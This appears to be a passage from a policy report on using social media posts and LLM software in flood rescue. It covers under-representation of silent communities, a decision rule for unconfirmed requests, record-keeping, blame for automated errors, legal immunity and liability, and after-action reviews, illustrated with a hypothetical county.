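In *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, Zou, Lam and colleagues studied the flood itself in 76 counties of Texas and Louisiana. From a 1 per cent sample of all tweets, they calculated the share of each county's tweets that concerned the hurricane. Between 25 August and 2 September 2017, when rescues were under way, the share was higher where more rain fell and lower where mobile homes, female-headed households and homes without telephone service were more common. These four factors accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in the share between counties. The social differences were clearer in this period than in the week before the storm or the ten days after it.

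The Harvey study may understate the gap because it left out counties with too few tweets to analyse. It also measured the share of each county's tweets that were about the storm, which can be high even where hardly anyone tweets. Only 1.5 per cent of the storm tweets had coordinates, so the team located most of the others using the address in the writer's profile.

Both studies compare whole counties, so neither can show which residents were silent. In *Mining Social Media for Improved Fairness*, Wang, Mihunov and Lam used census block groups, which are much smaller, and studied Harvey rescue requests rather than all storm tweets. They collected 35 geographical, social and digital-access indicators and built an index to show which areas were "overserved", meaning over-represented in requests sent through social media. Those areas tended to have more people who were young, well educated, insured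 and online, and who owned a house and a car. The researchers suggest that any software predicting where rescues will be needed should give weight to age, housing type and digital access.

*Social Media for Emergency Rescue*, another analysis of Harvey, appears to contradict this. It examines 824 separate requests that researchers could map, and its summary reports that communities sending more requests were more vulnerable, both environmentally and socioeconomically. Both findings can be true, because the number of requests depends on how many households are in danger and what share of them post. Suppose Westfold had 300 households in need instead of 100. At a posting rate of 20 per cent, it would send 60 requests, more than Easton's 40, and a commander following the map would send it most of the boats. Westfold would still get slightly too few, because it would have 60 per cent of the county's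 need but about 57 per cent of the requests.

The same analysis gives a good reason to read posts. About 41 per cent of the mapped requests came from areas that FEMA had classed as minimal flood risk, so an agency relying on flood maps would not have expected them. But *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) also warns that the people who most need help may have no access to social media.

The number of posts gives some indication of damage. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes an analysis of 9.7 million tweets in which the number per person correlated moderately with the economic damage from Sandy. However, a moderate correlation allows large exceptions. Anderson, Kogan and colleagues (2016) studied 41 Twitter users in Far Rockaway, a vulnerable New York neighbourhood that Sandy hit hard, and noted that some of the most affected areas were under-represented in online discussion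 of the storm.

Loss of power and signal is the most dangerous cause of silence, because the disaster causes these outages and they may be worst where the damage is worst. Sandy left more than 8.5 million people without power, some for weeks, according to *Nowcasting Disaster Damage* (2015). *Local information sources received the most attention from Puerto Ricans* acknowledges that after Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, most of the people whose communication researchers wanted to follow had no mobile reception for most of the study period.

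Poverty and age also reduce posting. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022) reviews research which found that poorer inland communities in Pinellas County, Florida, were absent from social media during Hurricane Irma. In their Sandy study, Wang and colleagues point out that people over 65 are more vulnerable in a disaster and less used to digital tools. The grandmother on Mill Street is on Wrenfield's map only because her granddaughter posts.

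A household appears on the map only if someone posts a request and the classifier recognises it, and language can be a barrier to both. If 20 per cent of Spanish-speaking households in need post, and the classifier finds 60 per cent of their requests, the map shows only 12 per cent of those households.

Other people post so often that they are far too visible. *Leveraging Twitter to gauge evacuation compliance*, a study of Hurricane Matthew, notes that a few users write most of the content. An anxious resident who posts 25 times a day should not count for more than a neighbour who posts once, so the commander's figures should always count households rather than posts.

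### How sending boats changes what people post

Sending boats can also lead to more posts. Neighbours who see a crew arrive learn that posting works, and some then ask for help online. Suppose every boat prompts two more households in its district to post. After the first round, Easton has 56 requests, Westfold 28 and the farms 7. The proportions are still eight to four to one, so the commander sends the same boats to the same places. But Easton's lead over the farms has grown from 35 requests to 49, so the new posts appear to support the first decision.

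Rescues can have the opposite effect, because people who are safe stop asking for help. If staff close each case promptly, Easton's count falls as crews clear the town, and boats can go to other districts. If old requests and copies stay on the map, the count keeps rising. Whoever closes cases therefore directly influences where the next boat goes.

This kind of bias can outlast the flood. Wrenfield's records would show most of the early rescues in Easton, so next year's plan might station boats there. Software that learns from past requests can repeat the pattern. Mihunov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Social media and volunteer rescue requests prediction with random forest*, trained a model to predict rescue requests during Harvey and checked it for bias on nine sensitive attributes. They found no obvious bias, apart from a minor flaw related to housing and transport. The result is encouraging,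 but the model predicts requests rather than need. Because people on the farms seldom post, a model could correctly predict few requests there and still pass the same checks.

The closest real-world evidence of such feedback comes from the recovery after Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines. *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* recounts a study by Madianou, which found that many low-income participants were living in temporary housing without a stable income a year after the storm. Middle-class social media users had recovered well, and some had improved their position because people had heard them online. Savings and secure jobs would have helped the middle class anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from posting.

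### When to act on an unconfirmed report

Many requests will still be unconfirmed when a commander has to decide about them. Let *p* be the probability that someone at the address needs the boat when it arrives, and *B* the benefit of rescuing that person. Let *V* be the benefit that the same crew would achieve elsewhere in the same time. If the crew goes, it achieves *B* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so the expected benefit is *p* × *B*. If it does other work, the expected benefit is *V*. The commander should send the crew when:

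*p* × *B* > *V*

Dividing both sides by *B* shows that the trip is worthwhile if the probability is at least *V* ÷ *B*. Any measure of benefit will work as long as both sides use the same one. The examples below use the reduction in a person's risk of dying, in percentage points.

The probability has to cover whether the request is genuine, whether the person is still there and whether the location is right. In the grandmother's case, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the request is genuine and she is still in the house, and a 50 per cent chance that the right Mill Street is the one in Easton. A boat sent to Easton then has a 30 per cent chance of finding her.

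At seven in the morning, the borrowed boats have not arrived, and two of Wrenfield's own four crews are waiting at the station. If a rescue would cut the grandmother's risk of dying by 10 percentage points, the trip has an expected benefit of 3 points. Sending one crew sacrifices almost nothing while the other is still available.

Even the last waiting crew should go. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of another urgent call during the trip, and the delay would add 2 points to that caller's risk. Keeping the crew at the station would then reduce expected risk by 0.8 points, so the trip is worthwhile at any probability above 8 per cent. The checker can keep phoning while the boat is on its way and redirect it by radio if the house turns out to be in Westfold.

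By nine o'clock, no boat is spare because confirmed households are waiting for all four crews. The next household in the queue has a 95 per cent chance of still needing the boat, and a rescue would cut the risk there by 8 points, so *V* is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 points. This is well above the grandmother's 3 points, so the boat should go to the confirmed household.

The grandmother would move ahead only if her probability were above 76 per cent. If the granddaughter replies that the house is in Easton, the probability rises to 60 per cent, still too low. If a neighbour then confirms that the grandmother is inside and the water is rising, it might reach 95 per cent, which would raise her expected benefit to 9.5 points and put her first. Two phone calls can change the order of rescue, so a county short of boats should not take staff off checking.

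An unconfirmed request can also outrank a confirmed one. If the post had said that the grandmother's oxygen would run out within the hour, a rescue might cut her risk by 40 points. Even at a probability of 30 per cent, the expected benefit would be 12 points, well above 7.6. Always serving confirmed requests first would delay her rescue.

All these numbers are guesses, and no duty officer will estimate percentage points at four in the morning, so the county can do the arithmetic beforehand and give the officer two instructions. While a crew is waiting, the officer sends it to any request that has passed the checker's first look and names a place the crew can find. When no crew is waiting, confirmed requests come first, unless an unconfirmed one describes somebody who may die within the hour. The first instruction stops applying once the last spare crew leaves, so it can't become a policy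 of sending a crew to every alert.

The formula also puts remote places at a disadvantage. If a trip to the farms takes 90 minutes instead of 45, the crew gives up twice as much work elsewhere, so the expected benefit must be about twice as high to justify going. A commander who followed the formula strictly would serve the farms last even with perfect information about them. Some counties will accept that to save more people overall, while others will set a maximum wait for every district. The commander should make that choice before the flood and put it in writing.

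The commander should also subtract the risk to the crew from the expected benefit of the trip, for example when the water is fast enough to threaten the boat.

### Whether such maps have improved a response

The most discussed case is Haiti. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck on 12 January 2010 and killed more than 230,000 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). Students at Tufts University in Massachusetts ran a public map of needs on Ushahidi, a platform first used in Kenya that lets anyone gather and map reports.

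Much of the information came from text messages. Rob (2010), who coordinated volunteers around the world, describes how they translated messages from Haitian Creole, which most responders could not read, and identified places not yet labelled on any map. The volunteers streamed the results back to responders in Haiti. The Tufts group then added many of the messages to its map, often with better coordinates, and worked with responders to flag those that somebody could act on.

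Accounts of what this achieved differ. According to a summary of the Institute of Peace report, responders on the ground soon began using the reports to decide how, when and where to direct resources, and the hardest part was verifying and prioritising so many reports.

*Macrowikinomics 2* (Slee, 2010) quotes at length a critic who thought the map's use was more limited. The critic accepted that it had contributed to search and rescue, but argued that voluntary reports from the public would never give aid agencies the detail they need to supply whole populations. An agency delivering water to a million people needs totals rather than the single addresses a rescue team can use.

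Rescuers found only 132 people alive in the rubble before the Haitian government ended the search on 23 January, according to ICT4Peace's *Haiti*. The volunteers' map of messages therefore cannot have led to more than 132 such rescues, and some of those would have happened without it. This limit does not apply to medical help or to deliveries of food and water.

Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011), in *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, set out to assess how widely different organisations had used the platform, particularly in the first phase of the response. Use is a better measure than the number of reports on a map, but it does not directly measure results, because a team may open a map and then go where it had already planned to go.

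The volunteers changed their methods afterwards. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action*, Ushahidi and other mapping groups worked with Andrej Verity, who managed information for the United Nations, and with established aid organisations on protocols to better supply the kind of data agencies needed. Ushahidi also helped to set up the Standby Task Force, a group of trained volunteers who can start work immediately after a disaster. Verity thought well enough of these changes to invite Ushahidi to collaborate during the war in Libya in March 2011, though the article said their tangible impact remained to be seen.

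After the earthquakes in southern Turkey in February 2023, volunteer programmers again collected pleas for help from social media and put the addresses on a public map. Their work is good evidence that volunteers can assemble such a map within days. To show that the map got people out sooner, someone would have to match its addresses with the rescue teams' logs and compare the arrival times with those at similar households that did not post.

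Research on Harvey comes closer to measuring a benefit, although for estimating damage rather than for rescue. One study used calls for help on Twitter to estimate which properties the flood had damaged in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. According to *Lessons from Harvey*, between 36 and 53 per cent of those properties were missing from FEMA's initial figures, and such official estimates can be several weeks late. A call for help is only indirect evidence of damage, so some of the missing properties may have been unharmed. Even so, the small overlap suggests that each source covers places the other does not.

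The disagreement over Haiti suggests that supplies such as water should be shared according to how many people lack them, rather than how many posts ask for them. Suppose 1,000 people in each of Wrenfield's three districts have no drinking water, and the county has 13,000 litres. Sharing the water in proportion to posts would give each person eight litres in Easton, four in Westfold and one on the farms. Sharing it by the number of people without water would give everyone 4.3 litres. The county can get that number from census figures and the water company's list of failed mains. Posts are more useful for finding individual needs that these figures don't show, such as a baby who needs a particular formula or a man who has run out of insulin.

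### Guarding against silence

The easiest safeguard is to show coverage beside need, so that officers can see how much evidence a low number is based on. The display for Wrenfield could look like this.

| District | Confirmed requests | Homes in the flooded area | Phone signal | Last visit by a crew or official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 40 | 400 | Working | 10 minutes ago |
| Westfold | 20 | 400 | Patchy | 2 hours ago |
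| Upriver farms | 5 | 400 | Down since 5:10 a.m. | None today |

The other columns show that the county knows less about the farms than about anywhere else, but an officer who saw only the second column would worry about them least. The map should give areas with so little information their own pattern, because officers could easily mistake pale grey for safe.

This kind of display matters more when software fills the gaps by estimation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Is Visible*, built a model that estimates the mood of posts in places with few posts by borrowing examples from similar cities. They tested it on the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California and on Hurricane Helene in Florida. In the city of Merced, borrowing raised the share of positive sentiment from zero to 34 per cent with no additional local posts. The team therefore recommends showing users how much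 of an estimate rests on local evidence, and intends the model to direct checking rather than to automate the allocation of resources. They add that borrowed data cannot recover the views of people who are absent from the platform.

The second guard is to reserve some teams for areas with few posts. If Wrenfield reserves three of its thirteen boats for the farms and divides the other ten according to the number of posts, Easton gets 6.2, Westfold 3.1 and the farms 3.8. The time needed to clear the farms falls from 75 hours to about 20, without anyone having to guess a posting rate. Clearing Westfold takes 24 hours instead of 19, because some of the farms' extra boats come from its share.

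A reserve can be useful even if it looks wasteful to a commander with 60 confirmed requests in the two towns. If 100 of the 400 flooded homes upriver need help, a crew that knocks on doors will find someone in need at one house in four. By comparison, only 19 per cent of the unchecked alerts from the software with the 2 per cent false positive rate were genuine, and crews usually have to travel further between alerts than between neighbouring houses.

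If the farms turn out to be dry, three boats will have spent two hours on patrol when they could have made eight rescue trips elsewhere. The commander should therefore set a time for the patrol to report back and, if it has found little, join the other crews. A deputy in a high truck, or a phone call to one farmer on each road, may be enough for the first look.

Census data can help decide which quiet areas to visit first. *Social Vulnerability Factors and Reported Post-Disaster Needs* (Crowley, 2020) compared 406 ZIP codes in North and South Carolina after Hurricane Florence. The proportions of residents who were over 65, were aged five or under, or did not speak English all helped to predict how many emergency needs people reported to FEMA. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* similarly suggests that an agency start with the vulnerable communities that sent requests, then look for others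 in the same or worse conditions that sent none.

The third guard is to combine posts with other sources, which works best when the sources fail for different reasons. Emergency calls are an obvious addition, but the 911 system received up to ten times its normal volume during Harvey, according to *Examining hurricane–related social media topics longitudinally and at scale*, and someone whose phone is dead can neither call nor post. Phone location data has a similar weakness. *Examining mobility data justice during 2017 Hurricane Harvey* (2021) found that it represented the population unevenly before, during and after the storm. If the farms look quiet in the posts, calls and phone locations, the commander may be seeing the effect of one downed mast in all three.

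River gauges, the power company's outage map and patrols do not depend on residents having a working phone. Wrenfield could adopt a rule that someone checks a district within the hour if a gauge shows water at the level of homes there and the district has sent fewer requests than its neighbours. Staff should also merge posts, calls and patrol notes by address, so that they do not send three boats to one household in Easton.

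## Recording decisions and answering for errors

Even a careful county will sometimes send a boat to the wrong house, and it can reliably explain the mistake later only if it saved what the officer saw when giving the order. Within a few weeks, the map will have changed thousands of times, the vendor may have updated its software, and the officer may remember little of that morning.

### What the record contains

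A good record lets an outsider reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's memory. It contains the posts that staff used, the model version and its instructions, the output on the screen, the checker's label, the decision, who made it and when. Staff have to save the output because an LLM can give different answers to the same posts, so rerunning it later may not reproduce what they saw. They also have to save the posts, since the people who wrote them can delete them.

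Suppose Wrenfield has no spare boats by nine o'clock, and the commander sends a boat to the grandmother's supposed address in Easton, but she is actually in Westfold. The completed entry might look like this.

| Item | Entry for case 231 |
|---|---|
| Posts used | Granddaughter's post, 6:40. Her private reply, 8:58: "Yes, still inside, number 14." Neighbour's post, 7:50, linked but not opened |
| Model | Version 5.3, which the vendor installed two days before the flood |
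| Instructions | "List each person who needs rescue, with street and town" |
| Output shown | "Elderly resident trapped upstairs on Mill Street, Easton", with a pin and no warning about the town |
| Checker's label | Confirmed, 9:04, M. Ortiz. Reason: "Relative replied." 40 posts waiting |
| Decision | Boat 3 to 14 Mill Street, Easton, ahead of case 212. No phone call before departure |
| Author and time | J. Hale, commander, 9:10 |
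| Result, added later | 9:32, house dry. 10:25, Boat 1 reached the grandmother in Westfold. Hospital treated her for hypothermia |

Staff cannot type all of this during a flood, so the software should fill in the first four rows automatically. The checker adds a label and a few words, and the commander adds the decision. If this takes 20 seconds per request, 500 requests over a whole flood would take staff less than three hours in total. Staff should be able to add to an entry but never overwrite it.

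The log also needs entries for decisions not to send a boat. Case 212 waited an extra 45 minutes because of the trip to Easton, and a log of departures alone would not show that.

### Tracing the fault

To find the vendor's share of the fault, the county can run the saved posts through the previous version of the software. Suppose version 5.2 showed "Mill Street, Easton or Westfold?" and the update removed the question. If the contract required 30 days' warning of changes and the vendor gave none, the vendor broke the contract. If it did give warning and nobody reran the county's test posts, the county is responsible for that part of the fault.

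The vendor may reply that the product worked in its demonstration. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the International Association of Emergency Managers' US council, told Newsweek that such demonstrations often use "controlled scenarios and clean data" (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). A demonstration with only one Mill Street would not show whether the product can tell two streets of that name apart.

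The instructions also contributed to the error. They called for a town in every case, so the LLM supplied one that the granddaughter had never mentioned. If a county employee wrote the instructions, the vendor is not solely responsible for the wrong town.

Ortiz, the checker, confirmed that the grandmother needed help but not which Mill Street she was on, and both have a number 14. The neighbour's unopened post mentioned a bakery in Westfold, and reading it would have taken less than a minute.

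Hale, the commander, relied on the label and skipped the phone call that should come before a boat leaves. Hale had also moved the second checker to the phones at eight o'clock, according to the shift log, which left Ortiz alone with 40 posts.

The boat would probably have gone to Westfold if any one of these faults had been corrected, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. A reviewer learns more by asking whether each person had the information, time and authority to act differently. Ortiz had the information but very little time, and Hale had the authority to give Ortiz more time.

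### Elish's argument about blame

A newspaper reporting this rescue might well name only Ortiz, whose name is beside the wrong label. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame for failures in automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

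One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. The press at first blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters involved, and the control room's design had hidden what was happening.

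Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

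Elish's third case, Air France Flight 447, has since become evidence on both sides. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the plane stall. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over, a standard that attributes any failed handover to the pilot alone.

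The French courts eventually reached a different conclusion. In 2023 a lower court found that Airbus and Air France had made errors of "imprudence" but saw no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that on 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal.

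The verdict shows that a court can consider whether others besides the operator are responsible, but it came 17 years after the crash, long after the public had read about the pilots. It is only a partial guide to a case like Wrenfield's, because an autopilot flies the plane, while software that analyses posts gives people information to act on.

Elish herself offers a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that the county should avoid naming anyone as the cause of an error until a review has finished.

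There are other reasons to be cautious about the argument. A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Operators are sometimes careless. Police said the Uber driver had been streaming a television show. If checkers expected every mistake to be blamed on the software, some would probably check less carefully. Wrenfield can hold Ortiz responsible for leaving the neighbour's post unopened without holding Ortiz responsible for the vendor's update or the commander's staffing.

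### Who can demand an answer

Several bodies can question the county, and each has different powers.

| Who asks | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elected county board | Question the director in public, cut the budget, withdraw approval | Its members may have approved the purchase |
| Auditor | Examine records and contracts, publish findings | Usually cannot compensate anyone |
| Court | Order parties to produce evidence, award compensation | Slow and costly, and immunity may block the claim |
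| Public inquiry | Examine everyone from the vendor to the commander | Governments mostly hold them after large disasters and may ignore the advice |
| Data protection regulator | In the EU, investigate and order an agency to stop using data | Deals with personal data, not late rescues |
| People affected | Complain, request records, speak to the board or the press | Cannot impose consequences alone |

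The people affected may also not know that anything went wrong. The household in case 212 saw only that its boat was late. The county should therefore tell that household and the grandmother what happened, without waiting for a complaint. The board can act soonest, so it could require the director to report to it within 60 days of every flood.

### Immunity in the United States

A family that sues over a federal rescue decision will probably face an immunity defense under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law. The Act's non-liability provision, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, bars claims based on a "discretionary function or duty" of a federal agency or employee in carrying out the Act. It covers failures to act as well as actions, so a claim that FEMA should have sent help may also fail. LSU Law's *Stafford Act* (2018) lists a 2009 appeals court case, St.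 Tammany Parish v. FEMA, which applied this immunity to FEMA's decisions about clearing debris after Hurricane Katrina.

The provision protects only the federal government, and only where officials had discretion. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, has a similar exception for discretionary functions. To apply it, courts first ask whether the employee had a choice, and then whether the choice was of a kind that involves public policy.

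Deciding which flooded district gets boats first would probably pass both steps, so the government would be immune. Carelessly steering a boat into a porch would fail the second step, because it involves no policy. If a binding rule required staff to confirm the town before sending a boat and they did not, the exception should not apply, because the rule left them no choice.

This gives agencies an incentive to write vague procedures, which can offer more legal protection than precise ones. The people who approve the procedure should still insist on precision, because a checker cannot follow a rule unless it is stated clearly.

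Neither federal law protects Wrenfield, so its immunity depends on state law. California's Emergency Services Act protects state and local bodies in almost the same words as the Stafford Act. Texas allows some claims over injuries from motor vehicles and motor-driven equipment, but it excludes claims over emergency responses that followed the applicable law or, where no such law exists, were not reckless. Texas courts have held that information is not tangible property, which makes it hard to sue over a wrong entry on a map.

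New York courts generally hold that a local government owes rescue services to the public as a whole rather than to any one person. A duty to an individual can arise if officials promised help, knew that failing to act could cause harm, and dealt directly with the person, who reasonably relied on the promise. A county with a similar rule should be careful with its replies to posts. If staff write "a boat is on its way", the granddaughter may stop looking for other help. A reply such as "We have your message, please keep trying 911" is safer for both the county and the grandmother.

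Some immunity makes sense because officers who feared a lawsuit over every choice might hold boats back until they were certain, and a county might stop reading posts to avoid being accused of misreading them. But immunity also means that people like the grandmother may get no compensation even when the error is plain. Immunity from damages still leaves the county board free to ask questions, and it does not automatically cover a vendor.

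### Liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier to claim against the maker of faulty software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Injured people need to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, whose definition of a product has caused legal uncertainty.

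The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its new definition of a product. Its recitals extend the definition to software that customers use online, including AI systems, and to products made for publicly funded services. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection may also be defective. But information does not count as a product. A vendor could argue that a wrong map pin is only information, and a claimant could reply that the software failed when it produced the pin. No court has yet had the chance to settle this under the new rules.

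Several provisions would help someone in the grandmother's position. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts judging whether it is defective must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Software that an agency buys to find people in danger arguably fits this description. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

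The directive also addresses part of Elish's concern. A vendor cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming a careless third party, such as a checker, and its contract with the agency cannot limit that person's claim. If an update within the vendor's control introduces the defect, the vendor cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was sound.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a fire service cannot use it to recover the cost of a wasted trip and needs a contract term for that. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage, but not a privacy breach alone, although the GDPR has its own rules on compensation. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so if an agency installs such software itself, injured people may have no manufacturer to claim against.

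The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, such as a claim that the agency's own staff were negligent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation in some conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

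Fault-based claims therefore depend on each country's own law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). That may change again, as EU lawmakers were divided by late October 2026 over bringing the liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unless the rules return, a family may find it easier to prove a claim against the vendor than against the service that sent the boat.

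### Counting what everyone missed

An after-action review is an agency's examination of its own response after a disaster. False alarms are easy to count because they appear in the log, but missed cases don't, so a review that relies on the log will make the system look better than it was. Practitioners consulted by Greenberg and Anderson identified writing these reviews as one use for AI. An LLM could save time on the draft, but if it works only from the log, the draft will omit any household missing from the log.

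Missed cases fall into several groups. Some people posted, but the query did not fetch their posts or the software did not flag them. Others had their posts flagged, but the checker rejected the posts or never got to them. Many never posted. More staff would help the checker but would not help people on a farm without a phone signal, so the review should count each group separately.

Emergency calls are the quickest way to find posts the software missed. Staff look for posts about each rescue address in the 911 log, and when they find one that the software rejected, they save it as a test case. They need to start within a week, before the county deletes most of the rejected posts.

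The overlap between calls and posts also helps estimate how many households appear in neither. In the flood that trapped 300 households, 65 posted a request. Suppose 120 got through to 911, and 26 of those had also posted. If calling and posting are unrelated, the share of callers who posted should match the share of all trapped households that posted. The estimate is then:

households in need = (posted × called) ÷ (did both) = (65 × 120) ÷ 26 = 300

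The two lists together contain 159 different households, so about 141 needed help and appear on neither.

Calling and posting are usually related, though. If a broken mast keeps people on the farms from calling or posting, most callers will come from the towns, where people also post more. If 110 of the 120 calls came from the towns, about 34 households would probably be on both lists. The estimate would then fall to about 230, and the county would miss 70 households. If people instead post mostly because 911 did not answer, few households will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high.

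Hospital records can reveal people missing from both lists, such as patients with hypothermia, near-drowning or a missed dialysis session. Coroners' records add those who died. A public health office can match the addresses and give the county only the totals, so emergency staff never see a patient's file. These records cover only people who were seriously harmed, and many others will have waited for hours and recovered at home.

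**Door-to-door surveys** are slow but can find those people. Wrenfield could choose 40 of the 400 flooded homes in each district at random and ask whether anyone needed rescue, whom they contacted, whether they posted, and when help came. If 10 of the 40 farm households say they needed rescue, the best estimate for the district is 100, though the true number could be from 55 to 160. At 15 minutes a visit, each district would take ten hours. Surveyors should also ask neighbours and shelters about empty homes, because the people who suffered most may have died or moved away.

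Someone who did not run the response, perhaps the emergency manager of a neighbouring county, should lead the review. Staff will speak more freely if the county handles any discipline separately. The final report should give missed cases and false alarms equal prominence, because a county that hears only about wasted trips will raise the software's cut-off and miss more people.

### Telling the public and correcting a record

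One jurisdiction in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops has published a report on how it uses AI. Before the flood season, Wrenfield could publish a short notice that names the vendor and the responsible official, lists the permitted uses, gives the test results and explains how to complain. After a flood, Wrenfield can add the number of wasted trips, the estimated number of missed households and the changes it has made. The notice should leave out addresses and any detail that would help a hoaxer get past the checks.

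Residents also need a way to correct the county's information about their home, for example after a hoax like the one in Wajima. They should be able to phone or fill in a form, and the checker should reply within a set time, such as 15 minutes during a flood. In the EU, the GDPR already gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

The checker must be careful with these corrections, because a prankster or an abusive relative could report that a trapped person is safe. The checker should mark the request "disputed" and keep its place in the queue until someone at the house answers or a crew has looked there. Once the correction is confirmed, staff should send it to every agency that received the original entry and add it to the log. If the resident disagrees with the result, someone other than the first checker should review it and reply in writing after the flood.

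### When to suspend the system

The decision to suspend the software is easier if the county has agreed on the triggers beforehand. Wrenfield might choose these:

- The software causes two boats to go to the wrong place for the same reason.
- The vendor changes the model during the emergency without consent.
- A random check of 20 map pins finds more than three in the wrong town.
- Personal details from the system appear somewhere they should not.
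- Urgent posts wait more than two hours for a first check.

The county can suspend part of the system and keep the rest running. After the trip to Easton, it could turn off automatic town matching and have the checker enter every town by hand. If the backlog is the problem, it could stop using posts as leads and keep only the trend map. A leak may require a complete shutdown. The official responsible for the decision should have the final say, but any checker should be able to pause a feature immediately and explain afterwards.

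If Wrenfield stops the software, rescue requests will keep arriving and somebody will still have to find them. Before the flood, Wrenfield should prepare a keyword search and a list of volunteers who can read the results.

The log helps staff repair the damage while the feature is off. They can search it for every entry where the software chose a town the writer never named, starting with those about people still waiting for a boat. The feature should return only after it handles the county's saved test posts correctly, including the one about Mill Street, and the responsible official signs the result.
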